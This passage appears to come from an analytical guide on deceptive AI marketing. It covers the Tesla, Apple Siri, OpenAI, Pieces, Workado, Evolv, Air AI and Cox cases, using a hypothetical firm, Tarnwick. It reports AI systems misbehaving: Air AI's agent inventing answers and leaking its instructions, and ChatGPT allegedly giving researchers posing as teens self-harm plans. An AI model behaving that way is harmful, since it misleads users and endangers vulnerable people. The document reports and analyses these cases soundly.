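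Tesla had also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier argument that the name described a real future ability, which depends on customers expecting their cars to drive themselves one day. The judge rejected the earlier argument partly because Tesla's website described the system in the present tense.

According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the product names had at least partly confused about a third of buyers about what the systems could do. That is a large share, even though most buyers were not confused, because the likely mistake is to stop watching the road.

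The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla would not be suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The judge ordered no repayment to customers because the case had not established how much they had lost.

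Tesla therefore kept selling cars. Electrek reports that the company also dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. But Tesla sued to overturn the finding on 13 February, four days before the DMV confirmed that the company had complied. It argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and had never proved that the names confused consumers. It also complained that the agency had known about the "Autopilot" name since 2014.

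Tesla made a bigger change in Europe, where regulators could keep the product off the road. In October 2026 it dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name there to help win approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", came after Germany called the old one misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. American customers still buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The European name fairly describes what the driver gets, and nothing technical prevents Tesla from using it in California.

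### Apple's promised Siri

A company that advertises a future feature may sincerely expect to deliver it, so the key evidence is what its engineers knew about the schedule. In June 2024 Apple showed a more capable, more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri Features* (2026).

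Buyers could see for themselves that the features were missing, and Apple announced the delay itself. Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued the same month, and seven related lawsuits followed. The central allegation, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarises it, was that Apple's marketing promoted features that did not yet exist. According to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), the buyers argued that they had paid extra for their phones because of those features.

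Apple did not admit wrongdoing when it agreed to the $250 million settlement in May 2026, and the law firm Loeb & Loeb notes that nobody proved the claims in court. The public therefore doesn't know whether Apple's managers approved the advertisements reasonably believing that the new Siri would soon be ready, or after engineers had warned them that it would not.

The Next Web reports that the settlement covers roughly 36 million devices bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and that buyers would receive $25 to $95 for each one. The $250 million fund can pay those amounts only if most buyers don't file claims, since it comes to about $7 per device. Even before legal fees, it can pay $25 per device only if buyers claim for no more than 10 million devices, or 28% of the total, and $95 only if they claim for no more than about 2.6 million, or 7%.

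Buyers may also get what Apple originally promised. According to the proposed settlement, as reported in Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, Apple expects to deliver further Siri features through free software updates. That would repair part of the harm, but a buyer who replaces the phone before the update arrives will have paid for a feature they never used on that phone.

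If Tarnwick wants to advertise an upcoming feature that compares two versions of a contract, its safest wording is "planned for spring". The word "planned" protects the company less if its engineers already think the date is unrealistic. The sales director should also know who will tell customers if the release is delayed until autumn.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind difficult problems, many still unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,103 of them on his public website, with references to published solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI staff used GPT-5 to look into problems that the site marked as open.

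eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew within a few days. The first post was modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed by writing that GPT-5 had identified 10 problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

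Unlike Sellke's phrase, which accurately described Bloom's list, Weil's made a claim about mathematics. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Fortune (2025), he explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper solving the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and Sherwood News called the episode an embarrassing retreat for OpenAI.

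GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding solutions that Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed, which is hard in a literature full of old papers with different terminology. An accurate post about this could have impressed many mathematicians. Weil could also have avoided the mistake by first asking Bloom, whose site was the source of the word "open".

The Decoder noted that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed Weil's post. The lawyers and editors described earlier could hardly have caught the error anyway, because it depended on what one word meant on someone else's website.

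### What a computer-checked proof settles

Eleven months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a real discovery. It reported that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer to the underlying question. According to the company's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the model's agents reached the result in about 88 hours, and another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

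Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author spells out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. A reader who trusts that program doesn't have to trust the author or understand the argument. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

This makes such an announcement harder to fake than a demonstration or a test score. Lean rejects false proofs, so a company can't improve its result the way Google could edit a video to make Gemini look better. But outsiders need the proof to check it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI first described the result to journalists on a call before publishing the proof, so at that point the journalists had only the company's word.

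Even if GPT-5 had written flawless Lean proofs for all ten Erdős problems, the claim that they were "previously unsolved" would still have been false, because Lean doesn't check whether someone has already published a solution. Nobody objected that the Navier–Stokes result had already been published, mainly because the problem was so famous that mathematicians would have known about an earlier solution.

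| What the announcement claimed | Does the Lean check settle it? | What other evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | Yes, almost completely | None needed once outsiders can run the check |
| The headline describes the theorem correctly | No | A mathematician's comparison of the headline with the formal statement |
| Nobody had solved the problem before | No | The published literature and specialists' knowledge |
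| The model worked without other people's unpublished ideas | No | Records of the model's training, its prompts and the data it could read |
| The work took about 88 hours and 10,000 agents | No | OpenAI's computing records |

OpenAI's proof concerns equations that include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid, a term that Scientific American described as often overlooked. Quanta Magazine still described the result as resolving the prize problem. But readers of a headline that said only "the equations blow up" could reasonably have thought that the proof covered a fluid with no outside force acting on it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in November 2026 about a later proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, which showed blowup without an outside force.

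### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, were also central to the argument about OpenAI's September result. They had spent almost a year on a related problem, using a method developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, a frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, can blow up under a smooth outside force.

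OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that it then set its new model to work on all the problems that remained open. Buckmaster published a statement describing his emails and calls with the company, in which he alleged that OpenAI had learned about his method as well.

Live Science reported that he was suspicious mainly because he knew of almost nobody else working on blowup with an outside force. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex. When he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or could read them, OpenAI staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He wrote that they did not answer when he asked again about training.

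OpenAI denies the allegation. According to Live Science, the company says it had not seen the pair's work, and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. A similar approach is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proposed the method and a capable model might have chosen it independently. But only OpenAI has the training and access records that could settle the question, which the Lean proof does not address.

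Willison reports that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic also stood to gain if the public credited the discovery to a mathematician on its staff who had used Claude.

### How far the corrections travelled

Corrections usually reach a different audience from the original claim, though few companies publish figures that would show how different. The Gemini video had 1.6 million views when the BBC reported how Google had made it. No comparable count exists for Chen's post, but it was a tutorial for developers and had drawn so little public attention that journalists could report its contents as news. Unlisting the video in 2024 kept new viewers from finding it on their own but did not inform people who had already watched it.

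The Erdős correction probably spread widely by comparison. Bloom answered soon after Weil posted, and press coverage focused on the correction. Weil deleted his post, which removed the false statement but didn't notify people who had already read it. With Navier–Stokes, readers learned of the dispute along with the announcement. Buckmaster had published his complaint by the time OpenAI announced its result, and Axios put the dispute in its headline, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

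Tesla's correction took the longest. The company had been using the name "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, about nine years before the DMV ruled. The agency's two announcements describe changes to Tesla's future marketing but do not mention any duty to write to existing owners, who are the people most likely to rely on the old name while driving.

Uncertainty about who saw a claim can also protect a company in court. A separate group of Tesla buyers in California sued over a statement on the company's website that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A trial judge allowed them to sue together, reasoning that thousands of buyers had probably seen it. In October 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision because the buyers could not show that every member of the group had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions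 Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues.

That ruling makes a claim spread across many channels legally safer for a company than a prominent one. A customer who pays for "Full Self-Driving" has seen the name, but it is much harder to prove that they read a particular sentence on a website. Apple's buyers settled five months before the ruling. According to Law360, the motion to approve their settlement had cited the many channels Apple used to market its phones as one of the risks of continuing the case.

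## Accuracy claims and what sales staff promise

A business that buys an AI tool needs to know how often the tool is wrong so it can decide how much of the tool's work to check. If Tarnwick's assistant misses one termination clause in 100, a law firm might let it read routine leases alone. If it misses one in ten, a lawyer has to reread every lease and the firm saves very little. Buyers often get the accuracy figure from a sales call or a slide, where it is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score in a launch post.

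### What counts as an error

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one. The company that publishes the rate decides what counts as a mistake and what counts as a chance to make one.

Suppose Tarnwick's assistant summarises 1,000 contracts, and lawyers find one mistake in each of 100 summaries, an error rate of 10%. If only ten of those mistakes would change a client's legal position, Tarnwick could call them "severe" and report a severe error rate of 1%. It could also count statements instead of summaries. If each summary contains 20 statements, the same ten mistakes fall among 20,000 statements, and Tarnwick can advertise one severe error per 2,000 statements, even though one summary in ten contains a mistake.

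Severe errors are worth counting separately. A hospital cares much more about a summary that leaves out an allergy than about one that misspells the name of a ward, and a single combined rate would hide the difference. But the seller decides which errors are severe, so the buyer also needs the seller's definition and the overall rate.

The result also depends on who looks for mistakes and how. A lawyer who compares the summary with the contract will notice a missing clause, but one who reads only the summary probably won't. If Tarnwick counts only the errors that customers report, its measured error rate will fall whenever customers stop checking.

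### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. Paxton's investigators found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

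Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That is one in 100,000, the same limit Pieces gave for its "severe" hallucination rate. A hospital would need to know how "critical" differed from "severe" to tell whether Pieces was reporting one measurement or two.

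A statistical shortcut called the rule of three can be used to estimate how many notes Pieces would have had to check to support its claim. If a random sample of n notes contains no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/n. To see why, call the true rate p. The chance that a single note has no severe error is 1 − p, so the chance that all n notes have none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the usual cut-off is the value of p at which it reaches 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

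| Notes checked without finding a severe error | Highest plausible rate (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 per 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |

Supporting the claim would therefore take about 300,000 notes with no severe errors. A sample of 100,000 clean notes would not be enough, because a system that made two severe errors per 100,000 notes, double the advertised limit, would still produce 100,000 clean notes about one time in seven. If the checkers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 notes in total to support the claim.

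Pieces had plenty of notes to check, since Fierce Healthcare reported that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At five minutes each, though, checking 300,000 notes would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could check them faster, but someone would have to measure how many errors it missed. If the checkers caught only half of the severe errors, they would need 600,000 notes.

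All this assumes that Pieces meant errors per summary. If it meant errors per statement or per word, it could have supported the figure with far fewer notes, but 100,000 patients' summaries would then contain many more severe errors than under the per-summary reading.

Pieces was not fined, but it signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state of Texas. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It also agreed to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on its products. That change is important because Pieces' marketing, as Kelley Drye quotes it, offered to draft notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", and a doctor who takes that literally has no reason to look for the rare severe error.

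Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The agreement lasts five years, although the state can end it after one. Paxton's announcement did not estimate the true rate, so the public can't tell whether Pieces was slightly wrong, badly wrong, or right but without enough evidence to support its claim. The agreement may not settle this either, because if Pieces chooses to explain its figures instead of having them audited, hospitals will learn what the number means but not whether it is true.

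### An accuracy figure from different data

A company that defines errors fairly and counts them honestly can still mislead customers if its test data is unlike theirs. Workado sold an AI Content Detector, which judges whether a person or AI wrote a piece of text. The company claimed 98% accuracy and said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT-generated text.

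Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The FTC said independent testing had found its detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, compared the product to a coin toss. The detector may still have been very good at judging academic abstracts. If it were right 98% of the time on academic writing and 53% of the time on everything else, a marketing agency with one academic text in every ten would get 57.5% accuracy, and a university might get close to the advertised figure.

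The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% as the detector's accuracy on non-academic text that AI had generated. If the test contained no human writing, it measured how often the detector caught AI text but not how often it mislabelled human writing as AI-generated. A program that labelled everything as AI-generated would score 100% on such a test. Someone who uses a detector to judge a freelancer's work needs both rates.

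Workado settled, and the FTC voted 3 to 0 to make the order final. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then each year for the next three. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The announced terms included no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

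Posting the evidence would help buyers more than the other terms would, because it would let them compare the test data with their own. Tarnwick could do this without an order. If it measured its 99% figure on typed English leases, it could say so beside the figure, and its sales staff could offer to run the assistant on a sample of the customer's own contracts. By the rule of three, the sample would need about 300 contracts with no missed clause to support the 99% figure. If the assistant missed nothing in 50 contracts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

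### Evolv's scanners and the value of a pilot

A security scanner can miss a weapon or stop someone who has none, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. Staff can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

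That phrase can mean that the scanner stopped half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, or that half of its alarms were false. The FTC presumably meant the first, because the second would imply that the other half of the alarms were real weapons, which is hard to believe of a school. At that rate, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. The promised saving in labour depended on the scanner raising few false alarms and missing few weapons at the same setting. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

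Evolv had also advertised a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A school that asked a salesperson for outside evidence would have received this report.

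A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that cancelled owed nothing further but got no refund for past payments.

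Even the cancellation terms were legally contentious. Melissa Holyoak, another commissioner, dissented from them because she thought they undid contracts in a way the statute did not allow. Ferguson thought they were at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority but accepted them because they only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments.

The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought and deployed more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The reasoning was probably that these schools had seen how well the product worked before committing more money. That makes sense for false alarms, which staff see on the first morning, but much less for missed weapons. If a student walks through with a knife and the scanner doesn't alert, the school records an ordinary entry, so a scanner that misses many weapons can appear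 to perform very well in a pilot.

A school could plant test weapons during the pilot, but it would need a lot of them. A scanner that caught all 20 knives in a trial could still be missing up to about 14% of knives.

### Promises to replace staff

Some sales claims are about the jobs a product can do rather than its error rate. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and Air AI, whose conversational AI makes phone calls, promised to replace salespeople and customer service staff. Air AI sold a package of coaching and software for $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to resell its AI for $25,000 to $100,000.

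The FTC's August 2025 complaint against Air AI describes the company's sales process from the first advertisement. A customer who left contact details got a phone call, then a video to watch before a second call, when the company tried to close the sale. Staff told customers that they were "perfect" candidates and that few licences were left. The company claimed that its AI "can do the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. One slide compared a human salesperson with the AI and gave web sources for several of the human's costs, such as $115,000 to replace one who leaves, but none for the AI's performance.

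According to the complaint, the AI often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. Customers had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The AI read out parts of its instructions, hung up on people and invented answers, and he decided he couldn't show it to the buyer.

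A contract can also weaken what sales staff promise. Air AI's staff answered doubts about price or performance by promising a full refund, and its contracts contained written guarantees. But some of the guarantees for licence holders applied only to customers who met conditions, such as making a certain number of calls with the AI, which would have been hard if the AI couldn't make calls. The FTC alleged that Air AI rarely honoured its guarantees.

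In March 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with an $18 million judgment. The company's operators would pay $50,000, half the price of the most expensive licence, because they could not afford the full judgment. They would also be banned from selling business opportunities, from making earnings claims without adequate evidence and from misrepresenting any goods or services. The order needs a judge's approval to take effect.

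Ordinary disclaimers can weaken a promise even when the company acts in good faith. Tarnwick's contract might reasonably require customers to check everything the assistant produces, because the assistant makes mistakes. But if a salesperson has promised that it will halve the time lawyers spend on leases, the requirement conflicts with that promise unless checking a summary takes much less time than reading the lease. Tarnwick should include checking time when it measures the saving, and its sales staff should tell customers about the requirement before they see the contract.

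### Cox Media Group's script for sceptical customers

Small businesses that bought "Active Listening" from Cox Media Group thought their advertisements would target people whose phones and televisions had heard them discuss a relevant product. The service, which ran from 2023 to mid-2024, used no voice data, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*. Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Customers who had paid to reach people within ten miles received lists of people from all over the country.

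Cox made the claims on its website and in sales presentations, where staff asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" Some customers doubted that the service could work, so Cox coached its staff to name Alexa, Google and Samsung among "570 different data sources" and to say that "voice related behaviors" made up 40% to 50% of the data. If a customer asked whether this was legal, staff replied that people had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps and devices.

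The figures made the reply more persuasive, but they didn't come from Cox. MindSift, a small New Hampshire company that supplied the service for Cox to sell under its own name, had written replies for Cox to send to doubtful customers. One contains the same sentence about 40% to 50%. The "we" in that sentence originally meant MindSift, but a customer who heard it from Cox would have thought Cox was describing data it had seen.

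The programmer Willison (2026) suggests that "active listening" began as a fancy name for ordinary ad targeting and that the team then got carried away with the metaphor. That may explain the name, but it doesn't fit MindSift's written replies, which list voice recordings from smart devices as a data source. Cox's sales staff may have believed what their supplier told them, but the FTC's case depends only on what Cox told its customers and whether it was true.

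Salespeople can mislead customers even without commission or quotas, which people often blame for exaggerated sales talk. The complaints against Cox and MindSift do not mention how either company paid its staff, so they can't show whether pay played a part. But Cox had prepared the answers, and an employee on a fixed salary who followed the coaching would have made the same false claims. Tarnwick should still be careful about paying the full commission on the day a customer signs, since that rewards a promise before anyone can test it.

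### When the supplier writes the sales pitch

MindSift and another small firm, 1010 Digital Works, also sold Active Listening directly, and the FTC charged them with the same deception of customers as Cox. It also charged them under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine with giving Cox the means to deceive its own customers. The complaint, *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, lists those means as marketing copy, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions.

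The law firm DLA Piper notes in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) that this appears to be the FTC's first such charge since it withdrew its order against Rytr. Rytr supplied only a writing tool, whereas MindSift supplied the false statements themselves, and DLA Piper considers a charge for that a traditional use of the doctrine.

Cox was liable as well, even though its supplier had written some of its claims. A reseller therefore needs evidence of its own, or at least the supplier's test results, before repeating an accuracy figure. The supplier also has to think about what resellers will leave out. If Tarnwick gives a reseller a slide that reads "99% accurate on typed English leases", someone will probably shorten it to "99% accurate". Tarnwick could reduce the risk by requiring resellers to use its approved wording unchanged. Fleischaker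 advises companies to check whether the material they give resellers claims more than the product can do.

DLA Piper counts seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases as cases about claims made to other businesses. It adds that without a settlement, the agency would have had only a limited way to get money for Cox's customers. Because the complaints alleged only violations of the FTC Act, the agency would have had to win an order in its own proceedings and then sue in federal court.

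Cox, which repeated the script, paid $880,000 of the $930,000 total. The other two firms, one of which wrote part of the script, paid $25,000 each. The FTC said the money would go to Cox's customers. The FTC's announcement gives no reason for the split, but it may reflect how much each firm earned or could afford. None of the three admitted wrongdoing.

The orders became final on 26 August 2026. They ban the three firms from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their use of voice data, people's consent to that use, and how precisely they can target a location. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to go further against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works by banning surveillance products and requiring the firms to delete data. The FTC refused because the firms had not listened to anybody. The group also worried that the orders implied secret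 listening would be acceptable if a company advertised it honestly. The FTC rejected that reading. It had already said in May that collecting voice data this way without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

The orders last 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) highlights the record-keeping terms, which cover evidence both for and against a claim. For five years after they last make a claim, the firms must keep any test, analysis or customer complaint that calls it into question. If a Cox employee finds that a new targeting service reaches the wrong towns, the company can't delete the analysis and keep selling the service. FTC staff may also pose as customers to hear what the firms' salespeople say.

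## Claims that a product or its testing is safe

Companies use the word "safe" for several different claims, and a company may have good evidence for one of them and none for another. This makes "safe" harder for a customer to question than a claim that a tool is 99% accurate, where the customer can at least ask how the company measured it.

### What "safe" can mean

Suppose Tarnwick's website calls its contract assistant "safe for client work". Tarnwick might mean that the assistant rarely harms its users, for example by leaking their files. It might mean that the company followed its own testing rules before release. Or it might mean that Tarnwick considers the remaining risk acceptable.

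To show that harm is rare, Tarnwick needs to measure how often it happens. As with an error rate, the figure depends on what the company counts and who looks for unreported cases. Tarnwick also needs separate figures for any group that might fare worse. A chatbot that harms almost no adults could still harm many distressed teenagers, and an average for all users would not show this.

To show that it followed its testing rules, Tarnwick needs records of the rules in force at the time, the test results, the people who approved the release and any exceptions they allowed. One release that skipped a required test disproves the claim "we complete every safety test before launch", even if the product never harms anybody. A company can also follow weak rules perfectly and release something dangerous.

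No test can prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. Tarnwick can make its judgement easier to check by publishing its estimate of the risk and fixing a limit before it sees the results. A company that sets the limit afterwards can put it just above the risk its tests found. It also matters who bears the risk. A law firm can weigh the assistant's faults against the time it saves, but the firm's clients, whose files could leak, don't take part in the decision to buy it.

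### Florida's case against OpenAI

American states have begun suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled people about safety. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and named both the company and Sam Altman as defendants. No court has decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responding, "Not so." Florida's definition of deception is close to the FTC's. Four of the public statements by OpenAI that the complaint cites show how differently that definition can apply to safety claims.

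| What OpenAI told the public | Kind of claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | A statement of priorities | The head of a safety team told the board that safety came third, behind products and revenue, and then capabilities |
| A LinkedIn post for parents, whose web address includes the words "chatgpt helps keep teens safe by default" | The product rarely harms users | Researchers posing as teenagers got a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use and self-injury |
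| Its Preparedness Framework, which called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems | The company follows its testing rules | OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week when the work needed months |
| A new safety team would get 20% of its computing power | A promise about resources | The team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines |

The statement about OpenAI's mission is the hardest to attack, because a company can sincerely care about safety and still make bad decisions, and a court might treat the statement as puffery. The promise about computing power is the easiest to check because it contains a number. But the law generally treats a broken promise as deceptive only if it was likely to affect what consumers did, and few people are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of how much computing power a research team was promised. So if Florida is right about the facts, the promise that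 OpenAI most clearly broke may be one of the least useful in court.

The post for parents is different because a parent might well rely on it. Florida describes several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. If the accounts are accurate, they show that the chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, but not how often it does. Some of the studies Florida cites are about companion chatbots or AI therapy bots, which may behave differently from ChatGPT. The test in which researchers posed as teenagers is more direct evidence, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, ran it on ChatGPT itself, and "safe by default" ought to describe what happens when an ordinary teenager logs on.

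Florida also uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". Florida treats this as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI could reply that it had disclosed the danger publicly. That reply would be stronger if the warning had appeared in the same place as the reassurance, because hardly any parent who saw the LinkedIn post would also have read a technical report.

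Florida's evidence about whether OpenAI followed its own rules comes largely from journalists' interviews with insiders. Citing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, the Florida Attorney General alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. The board discovered the problem only by asking for records, which shows why claims about testing need them. The episode doesn't by itself show that OpenAI deceived consumers, because Altman was speaking to the board.

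Florida also challenges capability claims in its lawsuit, such as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It objects that OpenAI shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm in advertisements and promotes it for managing healthcare on social media, without disclosing that it can be wrong. The same general promise of competence covers both uses, but an error in a seed-planting map costs money while an error about symptoms can be fatal, so the reliability claim is also a safety claim.

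OpenAI answered that minors need significant protection and that it had therefore put in place "industry leading protections and policies", according to *Florida takes OpenAI to court*. The state's demands, as listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), include limits on collecting children's data without parental consent and an order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The state can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Even if Florida won, OpenAI could presumably still truthfully describe particular protections, such as a filter that is on for every account held by someone under 18.

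### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

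The states object to implied claims of safety as well as explicit ones. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression through its nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, and through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. An age rating may influence parents more than anything in a system card because it is short, appears where they download the app, and looks like a considered judgement, although it includes no evidence.

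*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the five counts in Arizona's complaint against OpenAI. One accuses the company of false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings. Another accuses it of failing to secure the closed environments where it tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and of hiding the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Iowa brought a separate count over agent testing. The states want remedies including civil penalties, data deletion and court orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specific conditions.

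Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in the comparable litigation against Meta. Party politics may have influenced who joined, but it is a poor explanation for the whole dispute, because California's Democratic attorney general sued on overlapping grounds a month later.

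Courts in nine states, including Florida, will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. One court might find an advertisement deceptive while another considers it harmless. A national advertiser would then probably have to satisfy the strictest court or run different advertisements in different states.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with parental controls and stronger safeguards. The states accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe, but OpenAI's reply makes a different claim, that ChatGPT is safer than other products and that some risk is unavoidable. That may be true, but a parent deciding whether to allow the app needs to know how large the remaining risk is, and OpenAI would need to compare its protections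 with its rivals' to support "industry-leading".

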